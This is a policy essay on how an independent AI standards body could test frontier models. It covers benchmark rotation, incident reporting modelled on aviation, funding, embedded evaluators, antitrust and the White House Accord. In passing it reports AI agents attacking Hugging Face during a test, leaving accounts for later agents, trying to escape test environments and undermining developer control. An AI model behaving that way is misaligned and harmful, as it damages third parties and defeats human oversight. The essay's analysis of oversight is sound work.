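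The calculation supports the quarterly revisions that Hassabis suggests, but good tasks take a lot of work. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 existing problems, which took about 5,100 reviews to produce 500 usable tasks. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 82. At least 16% of the 500 tasks were therefore faulty despite the original reviews.

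AI can do part of the checking. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and OpenAI had AI agents and human engineers examine them. The agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 as broken, and the engineers marked 249. Automation saves work, but it seems to miss some faults that people notice.

New tasks also make it hard to compare models over time. If the average score falls after a revision, the models may be weaker or the test may be harder. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) puts models and tasks from several tests, including Cybench, on a common scale using item response theory, a method from exam design. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task is:

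$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. The model succeeds half the time when the two are equal, and 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher. If two versions of a test share some tasks, the results on those tasks can be used to put both versions on the same scale. The shared tasks have to stay secret, because if they leaked, the higher scores would look like an increase in ability.

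An easier remedy is to make an old test stricter. *CT0* uses a version of Cybench that splits its 40 challenges into 171 guided subtasks and allows one attempt at each, on a small budget. The strongest model in the comparison scores 56.1%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. This version is useful for tracking small models, but safety decisions need harder tasks rather than tighter limits, because criminals can try as often as they like.

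### Held-out tests and rotation

Held-out tests, which developers never see, protect against leakage and training to the test. They do much less to prevent saturation, because a model that gets better at hacking will also do better on secret hacking tasks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 language-model tests were saturated and that keeping a test private made little difference, though only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence. They also found that older tests were more often saturated and that tests curated by experts lasted longer.

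A standards body could learn more from a secret test if it also published a practice test of the same difficulty. If a model scores 85% on the practice test and 60% on the secret one, the developer has probably trained the model on the practice tasks or tuned it to them, and the lower score is a better guide to what the model can do on new systems.

Secret tests also leak through use. If the model runs on its developer's computers during a test, the developer's logs contain the questions. The body could run the model on its own computers or forbid developers to keep the logs, but it should still retire each task after a while. It could, for example, replace the oldest quarter of the tasks every three months. No task would then stay in use for more than a year, and each test would share three-quarters of its tasks with the previous one, which is enough to put their scores on the same scale.

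### Car ratings that expire

Euro NCAP tests new cars in Europe and gives them up to five stars for safety. In November 2025 Euro NCAP (2025) announced its largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009, and said it would update its tests every three years. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* had already given 2026, 2029 and 2032 as the dates for new procedures. A revision usually raises the standard for every star, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. Carmakers therefore know years in advance that a five-star design will eventually fall short of the five-star standard.

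Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a car's rating lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which the car earned it, plus two more periods. Ratings earned in January 2026 and December 2028 both expire at the end of 2034. Every year the manufacturer has to confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would still meet the criteria. If the manufacturer doesn't reply, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating.

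The rules for different versions of a car are also useful for AI, because they require more new evidence for larger changes. If another version's weight is within 10% of the tested car's, the weight difference requires no extra data. A difference of up to 20% requires the manufacturer's own crash data, and a larger one requires official crash tests. The new scores must be within 10% of the originals, and the overall rating must be at least as good.

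An AI standards body could accept the developer's own data after a change to the software around a model, but require official tests after further training. Common Criteria has similar rules for security products. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a cyber range that the first version never finished, so AISI warns that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release. Retests could use fewer tasks than the full test. On four models, the set of 200 CyberGym tasks described in *Feyospace-v1* gave results within one percentage point of the full test, with 86.7% less work. A standards body could use a small secret set in the same way, though an average score might miss a new skill that shows up in only a few tasks.

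Euro NCAP's timetable is far too slow for AI, because cyber ability would grow about 200 times within one three-year period by the February estimate. Expiry also has a different purpose for an AI model. A car rated in 2026 will protect its driver about as well in 2032, even if newer cars are safer. A model's weights stay the same too, but users find new jailbreaks and connect it to better tools, so an old result becomes a worse guide to what people can do with the model.

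The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a given date. Monitoring makes sense for a product that changes every few weeks. But the chemical industry's audits also checked processes, and later studies found no clear effect on emissions or accidents. So the certificate would still have to require regular tests of the model itself.

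### Triggers tied to capability

A calendar cannot anticipate a sudden jump like the one in spring 2026. The body could also replace a test as soon as it stopped separating the best models, whatever the date. Akhtar and colleagues offer a formula for this. They compare the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

$$R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m}+\frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

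*R* is the gap between the two scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap, and *m* is the size of the test. *S* approaches 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. Saturation is classed as high when *S* reaches 0.7.

The result depends heavily on *m*. Akhtar and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of tasks, to keep a few enormous tests from dominating their study. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 85%. *S* is then 0.85 with the square root, which means the test is due for replacement, but 0.10 with all 200 tasks, which means it is still usable. When the full number of tasks replaced the square root in their data, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, although the ranking of tests hardly changed. A standards body would have to choose *m* before it saw any scores, because otherwise it could pick a value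 to keep or retire a test as it pleased.

A second kind of trigger would apply to the model. The body might require a retest whenever a new version beat the old one by a set margin on a short hacking test, or whenever someone demonstrated a serious jailbreak. These triggers depend on someone checking the model, and a developer that expects a bad result may delay testing. The body would still need a fixed date by which it retests every model, even if nobody has reported a change.

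### Secret tests and the right to object

A company that has to delay a launch because of a test it cannot see will want to know why. It may be right to object, because OpenAI found many faulty tasks in tests that experts had already checked.

The body could keep only the questions secret and publish which abilities it tests, how many attempts and tokens it allows, how it scores the results, and which score leads to which restriction. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the lab sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A developer would then at least learn how its own model failed, which the June executive order does not guarantee.

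If a developer appeals, independent experts could examine the disputed tasks and the record of what the model did, without showing the developer the tasks. If they found a fault, the body would repeat that part of the test with fresh tasks. At Euro NCAP, a "retest" replaces an invalid result, which is not published. A "reassessment" follows a significant safety update, and its result appears alongside the original rating (*Vehicle Specification Sponsorship Testing and Retesting Protocol*). An AI body should copy this distinction, so that a developer can have a faulty test result replaced but cannot erase a genuine failure by fixing the model later.

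Appeals would correct only the errors that hurt developers. A developer will complain if a coding contest rejects its model's correct answers, but the same fault in a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look safer, so the developer has no reason to report it. The body would therefore need to audit its own tasks regularly, starting with those that every model fails. It should also publish retired tasks so that outsiders can check them, unless the tasks would give attackers a working exploit. Academics were able to expose the Nasdaq dealers only because they had access to the price data.

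### Turning incidents into tests

Real incidents reveal failures that test designers did not think to look for. In AISI's July incident, for example, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. A standards body would learn about such cases only if companies reported them, and companies have reasons not to report them.

American aviation dealt with a similar reluctance in the 1970s. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United Airlines had an incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but shared the information only within the company. The following year, the FAA set up a confidential reporting programme and had NASA receive the reports, since people would be more willing to write to an agency that could not punish them.

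Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days. They can telephone the sender before they remove everything that could identify the people involved. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Other reports go into a public database.

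A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can also avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within 10 days, if the FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached (FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021)). By the end of 2023 NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, but it cannot order anyone to act on the alerts.

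In August 2026 members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed an AI version called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which is separate from SAFA. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a precedent. Members would report any AI system that accessed someone else's computers without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a target after its operator suspected it was unauthorised. They would also report some near misses, and would preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. A company would still have to report an incident if its agent believed its surroundings were simulated, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*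 (2026).

SAFE lacks two things that made the aviation system work: legal protection for what companies disclose, and a neutral public body like NASA at its centre. Gabriel Accascina, who once reported himself to NASA for briefly entering controlled airspace without clearance, makes the second point in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* He proposes keeping individual reports confidential but publishing the lessons by default. A reader replied that lawmakers were unlikely to grant AI companies immunity after the summer's break-ins, and that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft even if the pilot doesn't report it.

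The aviation rules suggest an answer to the objection about immunity. Protection would cover near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment but was stopped by a firewall, but not an attack on another company's systems, which would count as an accident or a crime. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) draws a similar line between continuous sharing for learning and formal notices to a government body.

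Anonymity is harder to provide for AI labs than for pilots, because America has many pilots but only a few frontier labs. Anyone who read about a swarm of 1,200 agents could guess which lab they belonged to. A reporting system for AI should therefore also take reports from individual employees, whose names it could protect even if everyone recognised the company. It would also need a way to pass on flaws that affect several companies. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents software that sends one report to everyone who needs it. The software is still a demonstration and reaches only a few organisations.

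SAFE aims to publish reusable tests based on its findings. To turn a break-in into a test, the standards body would rebuild the network in simulation, replace the real names and exploits, and confirm that an agent can finish the task without breaking any rules. It would then run the task many times with each model and count how often the model breaks the rules. But once a full account of the incident is public, it can end up in the training data of later models, so the body should keep several altered versions of the test secret and publish only one as an example.

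## Who pays, who governs and who sees the models

A standards body with good tests can still fail if the companies it tests control its budget or decide what its testers may see. The 2026 proposals leave much of this undecided. 李 reports, for example, that SAFA's founders have not settled how a company would become a member.

### What industry money buys

Industry can pay for the computers and specialists that testing requires. A public tester depends on Congress for funding, and IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about 7% of what FINRA spends. A shortage of money also weakens a testing requirement. Under OpenAI's plan for compulsory CAISI reviews, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI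 had the capacity to review their models.

Companies that fund a standards body gain leverage over it. Suppose three founders each pay a third of the body's budget, and one leaves after a bad result. If the body held a full year's spending in reserve, which is FINRA's target, it could cover the gap for three years without cutting spending. A reserve of three months' spending would cover the gap for nine months. Founders could therefore give the body a good deal of independence by paying a large sum at the start.

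Companies can also influence testers in less visible ways. The labs that METR works with give it computing credits, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that outsiders working inside a lab should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a looser standard, saying that evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with a business partner.

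An evaluator may also hope that its client will buy it. OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a research company that is now one of its outside assessors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire turned the idea down. A standards body should still forbid such offers during an assessment and for some time afterwards.

### Keeping company money away from the rules

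In a July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy proposed a way to use the industry's money without letting it shape the standards. Nguyen was previously the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Their proposal divides the work into specifications, infrastructure and evaluation, and keeps the three structurally and financially separate.

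The specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Their funding would come only from neutral sources outside the industry, and no money generated by an AI company could influence them. AI companies would pay for the infrastructure, meaning the testing tools that all evaluators share. MLCommons or a similar engineering group could build these tools so that results from different evaluators would be comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would be responsible for the evaluations. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest pairing RAND, which has done classified research for decades, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The two would coordinate the evaluators already working in governments, non-profits and universities.

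For a hacking test, the specification staff might decide that any model able to break into a hardened network needs the strictest safeguards. MLCommons would build the cyber range with the labs' money, and RAND would run the model on it. A lab that disliked the result could not retaliate by cutting the specification staff's budget.

The design would also have each lab sign a single agreement to provide several years of funding and give evaluators access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Labs would lend engineers to help build the tools. To reduce the body's reliance on people from the labs, scholarships would pay for students' training in return for a period of service, and conflict-of-interest rules would discourage evaluators from treating the job as a step towards a post at a lab. The body would have to say plainly that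 its early results were provisional.

The plan's main weakness is that neutral money is hard to find. Government funding depends on politicians, and some of the largest potential donors owe their wealth to AI. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, would not qualify as neutral because its wealth comes largely from its stake in OpenAI. However, the neutral money has to cover only the writing of specifications, which costs much less than running tests. New York has raised $55 million in donations and capital for a university centre that will evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A similar sum could probably pay a small specification staff for years.

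Separation could also make the body slower. Testers are the first to notice when a test has become too easy for a model, and under this design they would have to persuade another organisation to change it. Requiring that organisation to answer within a few weeks would help. Company money could still affect the results through the tools, because whoever builds a cyber range decides which kinds of attack it can reveal. The specification staff would need the power to reject a range that was too easy or too narrow.

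### Who sits on the board

Companies have a reasonable claim to some seats, since their staff know which tests are practical and which safeguards users can get around. But given NASD's experience with its dealers, the independent majority Hassabis proposes is a sensible minimum. An outside authority should appoint the independent members, as the SEC does for the board that oversees auditors, because members chosen by the companies would offer little independence.

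It is also unclear who counts as independent. SAFA's founders considered Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, for scientific adviser. His expertise is a good reason to seek his advice, but he should not help judge OpenAI's models while he holds that seat. The field is so small that a strict independence rule would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. A workable compromise might be to let people with such ties advise on test methods but keep them out of decisions about particular companies.

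Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making these decisions without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would reserve board seats for public-interest groups and allied governments, and protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. They argue that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. But a board that also has to weigh jobs and inequality may have less time for cyberattacks, and could end up bargaining over test results. It would be safer for the board to control the budget, senior appointments and publication rules, and leave individual results to the technical staff.

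### Testing by permission

Outside testers have mostly worked on the terms developers offered. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning. That is generous access for a test of a finished model. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

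An investigation can also be too short. Researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

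Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Much of the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo instead proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

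### Two versions of an embedded evaluator

Amodei promised such access in September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

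OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors have narrower tasks and, in two cases, fixed terms.

| Evaluator and developer | Team and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Amodei pledged permanent access | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; METR can dispute redactions in public |
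| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
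| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

These assessments are more likely to show whether an agent might attack someone on its own, or whether the developer would notice. None of them mainly tests hacking skill, so a standards body would still need its own cyber ranges.

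OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive part of its programme. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. For example, if an employee mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need independent evidence or OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish this. Without either, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not reveal what the employee had said.

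Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI has since fired him, so he may have a grievance, but he also knows better than most people what the investigators needed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices and the investigations are valuable, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

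Anthropic's terms are clearly better, but six METR researchers cannot read everything a frontier lab produces. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replies that those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). METR also lacks the legal authority of bank examiners, since it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

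### Making access a right

A standards body could get guaranteed access through a contract or a law. The contract that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose would be quicker to arrange, but it would bind only companies that signed. Australia plans to require access by law, and a parliamentary committee there has recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Labs that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

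Companies have a legitimate objection to giving evaluators access, because the information that best explains a model's risks may also be its most valuable trade secret. A person familiar with Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations told Reuters that this had led to disputes and redactions. Each extra person with access also increases the risk of a leak. These are good reasons to control how evaluators store and copy information, but not to let a company choose which employees they may question. A body with a right of access could let the company object to a request and have an independent official settle the dispute within days.

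Guaranteed access could also make staff less candid if anything they said could lead to a fine. The Australian committee would bar regulators from using certain compulsory reports about possible unauthorised activity to impose penalties, but regulators could still investigate the same events independently. A similar rule could cover interviews with embedded evaluators.

### Publishing in full, in summary or not at all

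Full publication would let outsiders check the body's work, as economists did with the Nasdaq dealers and Responsible Care. But a full report on a hacking test would reveal the held-out tests and might contain working exploits for software that millions of people have not yet patched.

Publishing nothing protects both kinds of secret and may encourage companies to be open with the body. INPO works this way, and the June executive order keeps its cyber tests classified. But secrecy also hides the testers' mistakes. A proposal on the Federation of American Scientists' website (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*) warns that nobody outside the classified process has the expertise to catch errors in it. It suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards used in the tests. Their staff could hold security clearances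 and would not work for the agency that designed the tests.

A summary is the obvious compromise, but whoever writes it can leave out the bad news, so the rules on redaction matter a great deal. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI cannot ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. A standards body should have at least these rights. It could immediately publish each model's rating, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place, then release technical details after the affected software had been patched. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give developers time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for an exploit if the delay has a fixed limit and does not apply to the rating.

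Some findings would still have to go only to the government. Under the design by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, a small group with security clearances would handle these. The group could tell the testers which attacks foreign governments were using, but it would not write the tests. They want to settle this arrangement before the first classified finding, because national-security restrictions tend to expand if nobody has defined them. If the restrictions expanded far enough, the body could become an intelligence agency without the protections such an agency has.

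Embedded evaluators reduce the risk of spies stealing a model by working on the developer's own machines, but held-out tests would not stay secret there. The body could run the secret hacking tests on an isolated system, delete its copy of the model afterwards, and do everything else at the lab. A thief who broke into that system would find at most the few models then under review.

### Who approves the auditors

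ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its new assessments towards the White House Accord. OpenAI chose the assessors itself. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked the Australian government to set clear requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

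California's AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. A register makes auditors easier to find and complaints harder to ignore, but enrolling doesn't test an auditor's technical skill.

As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had California's attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Certification would have strengthened a developer's defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to take part voluntarily, but it would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them. If a certifier missed a serious flaw, victims of an attack could have found it harder to win compensation. The attorney general's office would therefore have needed enough technical staff to identify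 bad certifiers before people were harmed.

The FRONTIER Act calls its private assessors "independent verification organisations". Schemes that use such assessors resemble what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets, in which the government licenses private regulators and companies must hire one of them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats these markets as part of the legal machinery needed to produce rules, alongside registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents. Verifiers might compete for clients by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did. A licensing authority could prevent this by assigning verifiers to companies and secretly retesting some of the models they had passed.

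Under SAFA's plan, an organisation founded by the audited companies would approve the auditors. The plan would also create a conflict of interest if METR's founder, Beth Barnes, became SAFA's scientific adviser, since METR would presumably want SAFA's approval for its own auditors. A public accreditor such as NIST would avoid both problems. It could take technical advice from SAFA but keep the power to approve or remove auditors. This would require far fewer government staff than testing every model, since NIST would only have to check the testers' work.

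### What compliance costs a small company

Much of the cost of a review does not depend on the size of the company. Suppose that preparing models, answering testers' questions and keeping records costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for large developers, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

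Proposals usually exempt smaller developers. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* limits its proposed rules to a handful of well-resourced companies, and the rules would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them. But a small company can still produce a dangerous model. The body could instead charge members in proportion to revenue, as FINRA partly does, and test capable models from small developers for free. Large labs would then pay for their competitors' reviews, which they might accept because a disaster caused by a small lab could bring new restrictions on everyone.

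A fee formula would not help a developer that had no say in the rules. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry and exclude open-source developers from standard-setting. For instance, a test could require the developer to monitor every user, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. There may be good reasons to require monitoring for very dangerous models, but companies that sell only monitored access should not decide this alone. Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board, and SAFA should do the same before it writes its first standard.

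Mark Zuckerberg rejects joint oversight. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's position that no single public or private body should govern AI and that each company should make sure its own products are safe. Decentralisation avoids the risk that a mistake in a common standard would affect every company at once, but it relies on each company to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also publicly questioned new AI regulation. His company sells chips to AI developers and could lose sales if they slowed down. The founders of SAFA have commercial interests too, so neither side's motives show which is right.

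### When rivals may agree on a standard

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally allow competitors to write safety standards together, because buyers benefit from knowing that a product is safe. Courts still look closely at how the competitors agreed on a standard.

The Supreme Court's *Allied Tube* case of 1988 is a warning for SAFA. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which threatened the makers of steel ones. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, and won by four votes. The court held that the largest steel producer could be liable to a plastic-pipe maker, even though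 the association's rules had allowed the new members to vote. An AI body would run a similar legal risk if its founders chose a benchmark mainly because it kept out a rival's model.

A 2004 law gives organisations that develop standards some protection in competition lawsuits. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards against the harm to competition, and an organisation that has notified the authorities pays only actual damages if it loses, instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, it needs an open process with balanced interests and a right of appeal. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part, so it would not cover SAFA's founders. They would have to keep their staff from using the body to learn a competitor's launch dates or prices.

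A federal overseer would reduce the companies' antitrust risk. The Supreme Court has blocked some antitrust suits over conduct that the SEC actively supervises, because antitrust law would conflict with securities law. This gives FINRA's members some protection. For similar protection, an AI body would need its own law or a clear grant of authority, and SAFA, as reported, would have neither.

### When rivals agree to slow down

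Hassabis would let his proposed standards body coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. A coordinated slowdown is much riskier under antitrust law than a common test, because customers would lose new products and the companies would no longer have to compete with one another. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and that the agreement had delayed the equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

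AI companies would reply that their delay protected the public, whereas the carmakers' delay harmed it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978 from a society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it said cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not override that choice by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. A narrow agreement to pause until everyone had fixed a particular flaw might fare better than a general promise to develop more slowly, but no company could be sure in advance.

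The companies could avoid an agreement by acting separately. A lab can delay its own model, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's development, and a standards body can publish a test result without telling anyone to stop. But separate decisions offer weak protection when each lab fears that the others will continue, which is why Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman had reason to be suspicious, since a slowdown among the leading labs could also protect their lead.

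The Defense Production Act is one possible route, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to deal with threats to national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims, but the attorney general must first find that no arrangement that restricts competition less would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress designed the power mainly to help companies produce more, so it is unclear whether it could cover an agreement to stop production.

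A new law could be clearer. It could let a public official order every developer above a published threshold to pause, once the standards body had reported a specific danger. The order could expire after 60 days unless the official renewed it and published the reasons. The labs would supply evidence but would not vote on the pause. Companies outside SAFA would have to stop at the same time as SAFA's founders.

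## What makes a standard binding

Suppose a developer releases a model even though it broke into hardened networks in a test and testers got past its safeguards. Congress has not passed a law that gives any public official the power to order the company to stop. For now, the consequences depend on what the developer has promised, what state law requires, and what courts, insurers and customers do.

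### A promise with deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the Accord's four layers. First, each company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattack and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

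The signatories agreed to a set of deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put their controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, CNA (2026) reports.

Anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year, but judging the quality of the audit will be much harder because the Accord does not specify a common auditor or test method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and SAFA could supply some of them.

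If a signatory released the model in the example, its auditor would report the weak safeguards to the board committee. The company would arguably have broken its word, but nothing further would have to happen. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it is not legally binding, imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance.

A public promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that deceives consumers, for instance by claiming to have passed an audit it failed. But a company can avoid this risk by making vague promises, so the threat of a lawsuit may make pledges less useful. The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

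### What the states require

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's SB 53, which relies mainly on publication and reporting.

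A developer that released a model that had failed a test would therefore face the most legal trouble if its own framework had promised not to do so, or if it had lied to the state. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.006% for one that takes in $50 billion.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits, which would give the state evidence that did not come only from the developer. But a year is a long gap between audits when OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in seven months. Such audits also have little effect on a release unless the law sets the result a model must achieve.

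### What Congress would have to pass

To stop a release, a federal law would have to prohibit developers from releasing a covered model before the testers had finished, or from releasing one that had failed unless an agency gave permission. Otherwise the review would remain advisory, as it is under the June executive order. The agency would also need the power to demand the model and the developer's internal test results, because a company that expected to fail could otherwise refuse to hand them over.

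The agency would then need a quick way to enforce its decision. It could ask a court for an injunction and seek daily fines proportional to revenue, so that even the largest developers could not simply pay them and carry on. The law should also cover models that companies use only internally, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Companies would need protection from the agency's mistakes. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, suggests in his essay for the Cato Institute that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and name the federal court that would hear appeals. Congress could also decide in advance whether a developer may release a model during an appeal with temporary safeguards, such as limiting access to vetted defenders.

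### A failed test in court

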